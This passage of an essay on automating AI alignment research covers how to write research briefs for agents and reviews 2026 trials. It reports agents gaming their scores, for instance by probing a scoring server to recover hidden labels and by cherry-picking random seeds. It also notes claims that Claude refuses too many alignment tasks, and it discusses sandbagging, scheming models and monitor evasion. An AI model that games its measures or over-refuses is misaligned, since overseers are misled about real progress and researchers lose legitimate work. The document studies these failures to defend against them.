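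| Short tasks | Hours to days | Days for one behaviour | Individual lemmas, once a definition exists |
| Bearing on superintelligence | Indirect, though it makes early AI researchers safer to use | Possibly direct | Direct, if it works |
| Appeal to companies | High | Fairly high | Low |

Monitors are the obvious place to start. Hobbhahn expects early results there because much of the work consists of small variations, such as changing a monitor's prompt, adjusting its training data or combining several monitors. He thinks the field could make a lot of progress with almost no new insights.

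Someone writing a brief on dishonest answers can lower the risk of being misled by asking for predictions instead of explanations. An explanation that correctly predicts when the model will lie in new situations is much more useful than one that only fits the cases its authors chose.

Ontology identification needs to be divided, with people keeping most of the search for a definition and agents getting the parts that somebody can check. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post asked for this kind of question, where people can reliably check the answer, as with theorems. The commenter's favourite lines of research included Wentworth's natural latents, a theory of when different minds will summarise the same data in terms that translate into each other. In a brief, people might give agents one conjecture from such a theory and ask for a computer-checked proof or a counterexample. The computer would ensure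 that a proof was correct, but people would still have to decide whether the conjecture was relevant to ontology identification.

Choosing only problems that do well on most of the criteria would be a mistake. Another commenter worried that automating the empirical research without its theoretical foundations could start recursive self-improvement with no framework likely to work for superintelligence. Appeal to companies is also a dubious guide to quality, because striking but shallow results are easy to sell. That appeal matters less to a funder like Resolution, which will direct its own agents.

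### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) sorts the work by purpose. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments based on a given idea of what alignment means. Conceptual research involves working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work involves making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by having AIs inspect its training data or supervise it during training. Cotton-Barratt describes empirical work as science and direct work as engineering.

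Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though empirical researchers now do most of it and often find it the hardest part of their job. This is because the remaining empirical work needs almost the same skills as capabilities research, so companies will automate it without a push from safety funders. On this view, funders should focus on specifying good metrics for agents to measure or improve, which the automated work will otherwise lack. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reached much the same view in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, after running the Anthropic experiment on weak models supervising strong ones.

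Each type needs a different kind of brief. Briefs for empirical research are the easiest to write, because the author can usually name a test. Much conceptual research consists of tasks with no clear criteria of success, which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call "fuzzy tasks" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A brief can still ask for something that makes a person's judgement easier. Africa gives the example of a model's "persona", which researchers might define as a stable pattern that behaviour returns to, as a hidden factor behind many behaviours, or as a cluster in the model's internal activity. A brief could ask for a case in which the three definitions predict different behaviour, rather than asking which one is right. Somebody can then run that case.

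Instructions for direct work look more like a job description, because the work recurs with each training run. They also need tighter limits, because a mistake in direct work goes into a real model, while a mistaken experiment produces a wrong paper, which somebody may catch. Cotton-Barratt imagines an extreme version in which an AI that already cares about being aligned, and is honest with itself, guides its own further training. This would be much closer to full deference than to carrying out a brief, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that it would be difficult to know whether the AI had started in a good enough state.

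### What goes into a brief

Chen and colleagues describe a briefing that agents worked from. It has five parts: a definition of the fault to reduce, an explanation of the scoring, a list of benchmarks with the model's current result on each, a warning about a hidden test, and some hard rules. These were enough for improving a score, but more open-ended research needs a few other parts.

A brief should start with one question and define its terms. For example, the briefing on hallucination required a model to assert only what its source supported, to keep a correct answer under pressure, and to stay useful. The last requirement is easy to leave out, but without it a model could have met the other two by answering nothing.

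The next part of the brief is the reason for the question, meaning the decision that depends on the answer. Agents that only have to raise a score on a fixed metric can manage without this reason. In a longer project, agents will face choices that the brief's author didn't foresee, and they can choose sensibly if they know what the answer is for.

The background in a brief should cover what people have already tried, any known faults in the data, and current performance. Chen and colleagues had four agents survey the literature before the others began. The best method closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with the survey and 20.7% without it. They ran each version once, so the difference is only suggestive.

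The brief then has to describe what would count as an answer. Chen and colleagues combined each method's results on several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes 40% of the gap on all three gets 40% by either measure. The agents therefore got no credit for fixing some forms of a fault if they made no progress on another. For a research question, the brief also has to describe which results would mean the answer is no, or every disappointing result will seem to need another experiment.

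Rules about methods should ban shortcuts and otherwise leave the agents free to choose. Chen and colleagues allowed almost any training technique but banned using benchmark data and copying from a larger model. A second AI read each method's code before training to check for violations.

A budget covers agents' time, chips and reviewers' time, and people writing briefs are most likely to forget the reviewers' time. Each method in that study got about half an hour of training on one chip. Hobbhahn suggests releasing larger sums in stages. In his example, a new organisation gets $2.5 million and spends $400,000 of it on a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the last, up to $200,000. If safety keeps improving predictably as spending rises, the funder pays for bigger runs. If not, the organisation closes or tries again with a similar budget.

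Agents also need a stopping rule. If they test 20 useless methods that each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Chen and colleagues stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if the results levelled off. A brief for an open question should also tell agents to stop if they find that the question's premise is false.

The evidence to preserve includes the code, the raw outputs, every attempt, and a plan written before the results. In the same study, agents had to write a short paper on each method before they trained anything. The system then froze the text so they couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards.

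The last part of the brief requires agents to report failure. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish the idea that worked and leave out the promising ones that didn't, so the next person repeats them. Agents can record every dead end with almost no effort, but a reviewer also needs a summary of the important ones and, if the project failed, a plain statement that it did.

### A worked example

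Suppose a researcher's first version of a brief is "Find out whether we can tell when a language model is lying." An agent could spend a year on that or finish it in ten minutes. The version below uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words.

| Part | Usable version |
|---|---|
| Question | When a model denies a fact it knows, does a probe catch more of the lies than a second model that reads only the conversation, under kinds of pressure absent from the probe's training? |
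| Reason for asking | A developer already has AIs reading conversations and is deciding whether to add probes. |
| Background | Use the strongest downloadable model that runs on eight H100s when work begins. It knows a fact if it answers correctly at least nine times in ten under neutral wording. A folder holds earlier papers, code and a list of faulty questions. |
| What counts as an answer | Set both detectors to flag 5% of honest answers. Test them on 400 lies and 400 honest answers for each of four hidden kinds of pressure. "Yes" means that the probe catches at least 10 percentage points more lies on three of the four. Any other result on the full test means "no". |
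| Methods | Any probe, and any training data that the model generates itself. No access to the hidden conversations, and no change to the definition of a lie once testing begins. |
| Budget | 200 agent-hours, eight H100s for five days, and ten hours of a reviewer's time. |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the budget runs out or after one run of the hidden test. Stop after two days if the model has told fewer than 100 lies in practice conversations. |
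| Evidence to preserve | A plan dated before the hidden test, all code, every probe tried, and all conversations with their scores. |
| Reporting failure | Write up a "no" or an early stop as fully as a "yes". Include abandoned attempts and the strongest objection to the result. |

The biggest change is to the word "lying". An agent working from the first version could have counted ordinary mistakes as lies and built a detector of mistakes instead. One of the human researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues handled this by asking a model about each fact in two or three neutral ways and keeping only the facts it nearly always answered correctly. The usable version adopts that idea.

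The test compares the probe with a second model because of the developer's reason for asking. A probe that caught 80% of lies would be useless to this developer if the existing system caught the same 80%. Knowing the reason also helps in a case that the test misses. The probe might catch no more lies than the second model but catch different ones, in which case the developer should probably use both. The formal answer would be "no", but an agent that knew about the decision would have good reason to report that the two catch different lies.

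In the hidden conversations, the model has to be under the same kinds of pressure when it answers honestly as when it lies. Otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting pressure rather than lying. This requirement belongs in the reviewer's instructions rather than the table, because the reviewer writes those conversations and the agents never see them.

With both detectors set to flag 5% of the 400 honest answers, the setting depends on 20 answers, which is rough but workable. Flagging only 1% would be closer to what a real monitoring system needs, but the setting would then depend on just four answers. The sample of lies is large enough. If the two detectors disagreed on 30% of the lies, a ten-point difference between them would have a margin of error of about five points.

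The two-day rule protects against a premise that might be false, since a well-trained model may hardly ever deny facts it knows. Finding that out would be useful and would use less than half the budget.

At the prices in the previous section, the agents cost $800, the chips about $1,800, and the reviewer's ten hours of checking $1,500, which is more than a third of the total. Writing the hidden conversations would cost extra. A funder could save money by cutting the reviewer's hours, but then nobody would know whether the agents had kept to the definition of a lie.

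Even this version addresses a narrower question than the original. A model that denies a fact under pressure may not be much like one that has been scheming for months, so we would learn little about the second kind from a "yes". The author should add that warning to the reason for asking, so that nobody later cites the result as proof that probes detect scheming.

### Why specification is hard

People writing briefs leave out context because they no longer notice it. A researcher who has used a dataset for two years knows which questions are broken and which results nobody believes, but may never have written any of it down. According to Africa, Anthropic concluded that insufficient context and tools were still holding back automation, and responded with shared documents and better tooling. A simple test is to give an agent the brief, ask it for a plan and a list of its assumptions, and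 correct both before it starts work. This will reveal some of the missing context, but not what neither the author nor the agent thinks of.

Sometimes nobody has the context yet. Africa mentions Google DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AIs argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. Strong teams ran into obstacles that were hard to anticipate, such as juries whose members made correlated judgements. A brief written in advance would probably not have mentioned juries.

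Agents can also score well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to track. In one trial, Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a model processes). The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. In a similar trial on jailbreaks, some methods made the model refuse nearly everything. One left it complying with only 6% of harmless requests, and the evaluation rejected that method only because the rules set a minimum of 58%.

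None of that requires an agent to cheat, although agents in other trials did game their measures in ways the designers hadn't predicted. Hobbhahn expects the problem to get worse when automated researchers produce thousands of proposals and people have little time for each. He recommends a large set of measures that are hard to game, plus staff whose job is to work out how an AI might be gaming them. A commenter on his post suggested publishing each measure like software, with numbered versions and a public log of changes. Part of the test would stay private for comparison, and people would earn a bounty for showing how to raise the score without making anything safer.

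Briefs go out of date as well. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the model's starting score on it was between 0.05 and 0.9, because there is little to learn from a test that a model nearly always fails or passes. A stronger model might start at 0.97, and the brief would then need a new benchmark. Research findings can also go out of date. Wen and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on small models, but thought they might work on more capable ones. A good brief therefore includes a rule for choosing the model and the test, as the worked example does for the model, and an instruction to measure the starting score again before the agents begin.

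The right size for a task changes too. If time horizons double every three and a half months, a single agent may be able to do a whole project ten and a half months after it was split into eight pieces to suit the agents of the time. Newer models can also be less willing to do the work. Africa reports signs from inside the UK AI Security Institute that Claude refuses too many alignment research tasks. A brief that asks for hundreds of lies seems likely to provoke a refusal, though explaining the purpose might help.

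Adding detail to a brief to fix these problems can also lock in the author's mistakes. Wen and colleagues first gave their agents a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a small test, running the full training and analysing the results. The agents did better without it. They tested a doubtful assumption with a small experiment before committing to a full one, whereas under the fixed workflow they had moved to the full experiment too soon.

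Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, but this worked much worse than giving agents loosely described directions. Many of the ideas were similar, and many that sounded principled failed in practice after the agents had already committed to trying them. These findings come from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

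It isn't clear how much even a loose direction helps. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents and found that giving each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a better final result. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, the agents explored more widely at first, but converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts and did no better than agents without human ideas. The ideas didn't harm their results either, perhaps because the instructions were so permissive. Agents were told to implement the human's method faithfully, then improve it, and drop it if something else clearly did better after a fair trial.

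Any brief can sensibly be strict about the question, the test and the forbidden shortcuts, while presenting ideas about method as suggestions that the agents may abandon.

### Will AIs write better briefs themselves?

AIs good enough to carry out these briefs may also be good enough to write them, in which case people who spend a year on briefs now will have wasted that year. Hobbhahn partly agrees, and wants people to prepare now mainly for the head start.

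For some parts of a brief, the objection already looks right. Agents search the literature quickly, and in the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents' best methods beat those that human researchers proposed, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs. A person who spends a week specifying learning rates for an experiment in 2027 is probably wasting their time. Claude wrote a poor pool of ideas for Wen and colleagues, which is some evidence against the objection, but that was an older model.

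A brief's reason for asking the question and its test of success depend on what people want to know and what evidence would change their minds. An AI can propose both. But if one system chooses the question, writes the test and then passes it, people learn very little, whether the system is scheming or just mistaken in the same way at every step. Using a different model to write the test would help if the two models didn't make the same mistakes.

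Even if AI systems wrote perfect briefs, people would still need a lot of time to choose which ones to run. Suppose agents produce 1,000 briefs overnight and a reviewer needs half an hour to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take one person 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, in a crunch time that might last a year. People who had already agreed on the fifty questions they most needed answered could start the next morning and let the agents rewrite the methods.

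Researchers should probably write short briefs now and put most of their effort into definitions, hidden tests and agreement about which decisions matter. Those parts take the longest to produce, even in a hurry. The details of method can wait until the model that will do the work is available.

### Earlier collections of tasks

In 2022 Ought, the organisation developing the AI research assistant Elicit, ran a Prize for Alignment Research Tasks, offering between $200 and $2,000 for each task it accepted. Ought wanted to find out whether AI could substantially help with alignment before it transformed the world. Leike and Christiano thought it could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought any AI able to do such research would already be dangerous. Ought suspected that people might mean different tasks by "alignment research", and hoped concrete examples would show whether they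 really disagreed.

Each entry described who needed the task done and why, what the AI would receive, and what it should return. An entry could also exclude information, such as anything published after a given date. Entrants supplied between two and twenty worked examples. In one of Ought's own examples, a researcher asks for a new way to get a model to report what it knows, then asks how the idea could fail.

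One entrant proposed an AI that would read old writing on alignment and point out hidden errors. The entrant argued that it could be wrong nearly every time and still be worth running, because a single real discovery might change the whole field. Another reader suggested an AI that would take any approach to alignment and predict why Yudkowsky would think it doomed.

These tasks were much smaller than a modern research brief. They had no budget or stopping rule, because the models of the time mostly turned one piece of text into another. Ought's format did include a sample of a good answer, which most briefs lack. Ought also warned that tasks written separately from the systems meant to do them would fit those systems badly, so a model's failure on a task would be only weak evidence against automation. The same applies to briefs that nobody tries on an agent until crunch time.

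*Why We Need More Shovel-Ready AI Notkilleveryoneism Megaproject Proposals* made a similar argument about projects for human teams. ("Notkilleveryoneism" is a half-joking name for research on preventing AI from killing everyone.) The post argued that governments might suddenly put enormous sums into AI safety, and that good proposals would then be scarcer than money. A shovel-ready proposal would let work start within weeks and name the people who could begin. A brief for AIs could usefully name the person who will check the result.

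More recent efforts have focused on conceptual work, where tests are hardest to write. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* recommends collecting training data and benchmarks for philosophical and strategic reasoning, and training people to manage the AIs that do this reasoning. Forethought also points to a dataset by Oesterheld and colleagues, in which thoughtful people rated conceptual arguments. It estimates, however, that useful training would need dozens of times as many ratings.

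## What AI researchers have delivered so far

In 2026 several groups gave AI agents research tasks much like these briefs and published what the agents produced. Two well-documented trials were on alignment problems. The largest trial overall was in mathematics, where results are much easier to check.

### Training a strong model from a weak one's labels

The experiment by Wen and colleagues was on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The weak model represents human supervisors, and the strong model represents future AIs with more knowledge than their supervisors. If the strong model only learns to copy the weak model's labels, it also learns to copy the mistakes in them. But the strong model may already be capable of more accurate answers, and a good training method would draw them out.

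Each method's score was the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

share recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75, because it closes 15 points of the 20-point gap.

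Both models were small and downloadable, one with about half a billion parameters and the other with about four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total. Each started with a deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some of the training data more weight. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but shared their findings and code. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server for scoring as often as they liked. Their best method scored 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

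If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh as many as the agents. The costs were closer, since those 112 hours would have cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid human researchers. The two researchers were also only tuning methods that other people had invented, so their result of 0.23 is a poor guide to what they could have achieved by inventing their own.

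One of the agents' simpler methods trained the strong model on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then continued more gently on all of them, and scored 0.68. A more elaborate method, which scored 0.78, estimated where the teacher tended to make mistakes, used the strong model's judgement to correct the labels, trained on the corrected labels, and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail, but they could still understand the methods. Checking them took far less time than inventing them would have, which is encouraging for anyone worried about the cost of reviewers.

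### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to datasets in mathematics and coding, where the models had to judge whether an answer was correct. They allowed changes to the methods' settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human-tuned baseline, according to Anthropic. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

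A test in Anthropic's production training system was less successful. The researchers used the label-correcting method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on data about helpful replies, and the result improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in this test as the agents' most effective one, but according to the technical report, it is the one that scored 0.78. If the technical report is right, the method that scored 0.97 hasn't been tested in production.

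Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out Sonnet's existing knowledge poorly, because they asked it for a one-letter choice with no reasoning. They tried only one method on one model, so the failure isn't strong evidence against the other methods. But this was the test closest to real use, and the agents tended to find tricks that suited the particular models and data they were given. Chen and colleagues had the same problem in their prompt-injection trial.

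### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and had the strong model choose it without using the weak teacher. In coding, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which worked. They also grouped the programs by the AI that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. The researchers had taken programs from many different AIs so that no single AI's style would reveal which programs were correct.

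Agents also used the scoring server to recover hidden labels. An agent could submit a full set of predictions, change its answer on one example from A to B, and submit again. If the score went up, B was correct. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

In another trick, agents tried many random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), kept the model with the best score, and used it to train the next one. The same method gets a slightly different score with each seed, so the best of 20 equally good runs would score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average through luck alone.

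Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it detected and argues that the gaming doesn't invalidate the results. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. In mathematics and coding, harder test problems didn't reliably expose the shortcuts, because the same shortcuts worked on them too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. By that reasoning, the scores of 0.94 and 0.47 are more informative than the 0.97.

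### Mathematics at scale

OpenAI's work in mathematics is the closest thing so far to running thousands of briefs at once. The company started with a small batch, publishing results around the start of August 2026 on ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model found the solutions, and people used the same model to write them up. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, appears to put the total cost of the ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean up to $2,000 for each. He also noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

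A newer OpenAI model began training on August 28, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and by September 21 it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a Millennium Prize problem, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. On October 6 the company posted 722 papers on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

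The model therefore produced something worth posting on about 9% of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that it fully solved 63% of these 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover 6% of the problems it attempted. They note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so the rate probably depends a lot on which problems people choose.

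An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. But a funder also has to pay for the failures. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 attempts together cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a posted result and $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. Even $17,000 is very cheap for a solution to a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

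The success rate matters more to the people writing briefs. If agents completed only 9% of a dozen briefs, the researcher who wrote them would get about one result, no more than they would get by spending the same time on a single project. The rate for alignment briefs is probably higher, since most should be easier than famous open problems. Still, the 9% figure is a reason to try a few briefs on agents before writing hundreds.

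### Errors and computer-checked proofs

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers, which contained a sign error, within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Some of the papers build on one another. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two other results from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate the proof.

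Around 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). None of the three withdrawn papers had any Lean code.

Lean checks only that a proof proves the statement in the code, which may not be the statement in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One of the papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper.

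Somebody also has to check that the code states the intended theorem. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this mistake quickly, but one could be harder to spot in a longer formalisation. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry, the essential definitions alone took around 5,600 lines.

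Some people worried that agents would game Lean too, by exploiting a bug in the proof checker instead of finding a proof, because AI had become very good at discovering such bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this worry theoretical because he has not seen an agent try it unless explicitly asked to. Agents behaved better here than in the weak-to-strong trial, perhaps because a proof checker offers far fewer shortcuts than a dataset.

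Breitner, a Lean developer, closely supervised Claude while it wrote a new proof checker and proved the checker consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the checker can check Lean's entire main library in about 100 seconds. Weeks later, mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This is a small example of the safety feedback loop, since an AI helped build a tool that people then used to check another AI's work.

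### What the mathematics results leave open

The day after the release, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had not explained its procedure. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might work only in a field where a computer can check the answers. He also complained that nobody knew the failure rate, but the figure of 4,000 attempts largely resolves this complaint.

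His question about other fields is harder to dismiss. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much mathematical judgement people put into the rest. A prompt could be one sentence or contain a month of an expert's thinking about which approach to try. At least one major result also did not come from the standard procedure. This was a proof that the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues think the proof took much more than three hours of computing.

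In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for the results but had no doubt that mathematicians would find some if they understood the new ideas. Understanding them will take a long time. If a specialist needed a week for each paper, reading all 722 would take about 14 years. An alignment team with a similar number of papers would have to use the results within months, or else let AIs do the understanding as well.

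### An attack on a signature scheme

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one human researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the attack. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in model use. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

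That is almost $1,700 an hour, or 76 times the hourly cost of an agent in the weak-to-strong trial, so a budget based on that trial's hourly rate would have been far too low. Much of the difference probably comes from using a more expensive model and running many copies at once.

In Anthropic's July cryptography work, the researcher gave the model general encouragement as well as technical direction. One prompt that Willison quotes asked for "proper research to find genuinely hard findings" and began with "again", so the researcher had evidently said something similar before. The model seems to have needed pushing to go beyond easy results. A brief for an overnight run would need to include such instructions from the start.

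### A biology finding with a disputed human role

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that a team at the University of Copenhagen had shared unpublished work with Claude before Anthropic announced the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research there, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team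 could not read them.

If Mestre is right about the guidance, the finding is evidence that agents can search quickly once an expert has told them where to look. If Anthropic's account is right, the agents also did much of the work of choosing where to look. The difference matters to anyone planning a handoff, and only a full record of the prompts and the agents' work could show which account is right.

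| Trial | Instructions | AI labour and cost | Result | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision (Wen and colleagues) | A score to raise and a vague starting direction | 9 agents, 800 hours, $18,000 | 0.97, against 0.23 for two people, but no clear gain in production | Chose the problem, built the datasets, removed gamed entries |
| Measurable faults (Chen and colleagues) | A briefing with benchmarks and rules | 60 runs of up to 48 hours, about $4 per agent-hour | Best methods beat those that people proposed, and human ideas made no difference | Chose the faults and benchmarks |
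| Open problems in mathematics (OpenAI) | Mostly one prompt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | Papers on 372 of about 4,000 problems | Chose the problems and wrote the prompts |
| Attack on HAWK (Anthropic) | Repeated requests for hard findings | 60 hours, about $100,000 | Effectively halved the key strength | One researcher throughout |
| CRISPR-like enzymes (Anthropic) | A search of DNA databases | About 950 agents for 21 hours | A new system of unknown function | Disputed |

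### Which alignment work these trials resemble

The trials most resemble alignment work in which agents improve a method and have a good way to measure its results, such as improving monitors for coding agents or reducing sycophancy and other faults that researchers can already test for. Funders could hand such work to AI agents now if they kept a new dataset hidden for the final test and expected some of the methods to fail on larger models.

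Finding the HAWK attack is similar to testing a safety method by trying to break it. An agent might look for an input that makes a monitor miss sabotage, and anyone could confirm the attack by running it. Since HAWK had survived two years of review, AIs might also break safety methods that people currently consider sound. If an agent found no attack, that would be much weaker evidence about the method's safety, especially if the agent might be sandbagging.

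The mathematics results are encouraging for the parts of alignment theory where someone has stated a precise conjecture. About a fifth of the results on the 372 problems were counterexamples, so a model like this could also help theorists discard bad definitions. But the problems in OpenAI's release came from a field with an agreed language for stating them exactly, while researchers in ontology identification and much of agent foundations are still looking for the right way to state their problems.

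Even the weak-to-strong trial differs from the problem it represents. The researchers had the correct labels and hid them from the agents, so they could score every method. When people supervise an AI that knows more than they do, nobody will have correct labels to score methods against. People will have to trust methods that were tested on problems with known answers, and the evidence that methods carry over to other problems is the weakest part of the trial. The strong model was also small and probably had no aims to hide. A scheming model might deliberately learn the wrong lesson from its teacher, a problem these agents never had to deal with.

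Agents in these trials did not have to decide what researchers should measure, or combine many uncertain findings into a judgement about whether a new model is dangerous. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge less clear-cut work, such as planning a research project. That would require methods developed on tasks with known answers to work on tasks without them, but in this trial one of the two methods failed to carry over even from chat to code.

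## Checking the results

Someone eventually has to use this research to decide whether a new model is safe enough to deploy. That decision can go wrong even if all the AI systems doing the research are honest, because they still make mistakes and people can combine sound results badly. Deliberately deceptive systems would make matters worse and require different defences, but the difficulties of checking are easier to understand without them.

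### From research reports to a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe automated alignment research as a chain in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. Every round has to end in a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next generation is to be scheming, given all the research so far. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then start work on assessing their successors.

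A low estimate of the chance that a model is scheming is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about one in every 100 models given a 1% chance turns out to be a schemer. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a programme whose research looks convincing and whose assessment shows low risk, when both are wrong. If a programme instead failed because nobody found a way to align the next model, people would know and could stop.

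Some of the work behind a safety assessment is crisp, which means that experts can agree on whether it was done correctly, as they can with a mathematical proof. Other work is fuzzy. People do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can write down exact rules for them. Problems arise with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement errs systematically, and a safety assessment can't avoid these.

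One such task is deciding what a measurement shows about alignment. Researchers can't put a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models that they have deliberately made faulty. Somebody then has to judge how much can be inferred about the real model from a good result on the substitute. Combining many such results is just as hard, because studies that share assumptions or methods can all be wrong for the same reason.

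People judge these tasks badly, so they can't reliably correct agents' mistakes on them, and agents trained on people's verdicts will learn people's mistakes. A report might be wrong because it treats a test of politeness as a test of honesty. Even if every report is right within its stated uncertainty, the overall assessment might be far too confident because whoever combined the reports treated them as independent.

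Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves needed a medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction works well in physics, where ideas are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, people might learn that an assessment was too optimistic only by deploying a misaligned superintelligence.

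### Why AI-made research may be harder to check

All of this would apply to research by people too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect hidden errors to be worse in research by AIs.

Developers train agents partly on human approval, and this optimisation pressure removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose 100 reports contain one error each, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in all. If training on their verdicts reduces each kind of error by the share they caught, the next 100 reports will contain 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers will catch about 9 of these 50.

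The research has improved, since 41 errors get through instead of 50. But anyone who still assumes that reviewers catch half of all errors will see that they caught nine and conclude that only nine more got through. Training could also teach agents new ways to make wrong results look right, in which case the number of hidden errors might rise.

Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't make and a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Models can pick up on much subtler clues, including who wrote a text.

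The third reason is that agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. The fourth is that an assessment based on thousands of AI reports has far more places for hidden connections, and reviewers in a hurry catch less. Finally, a solution for superintelligence might depend on concepts that people can't follow, so nobody could find an error in it.

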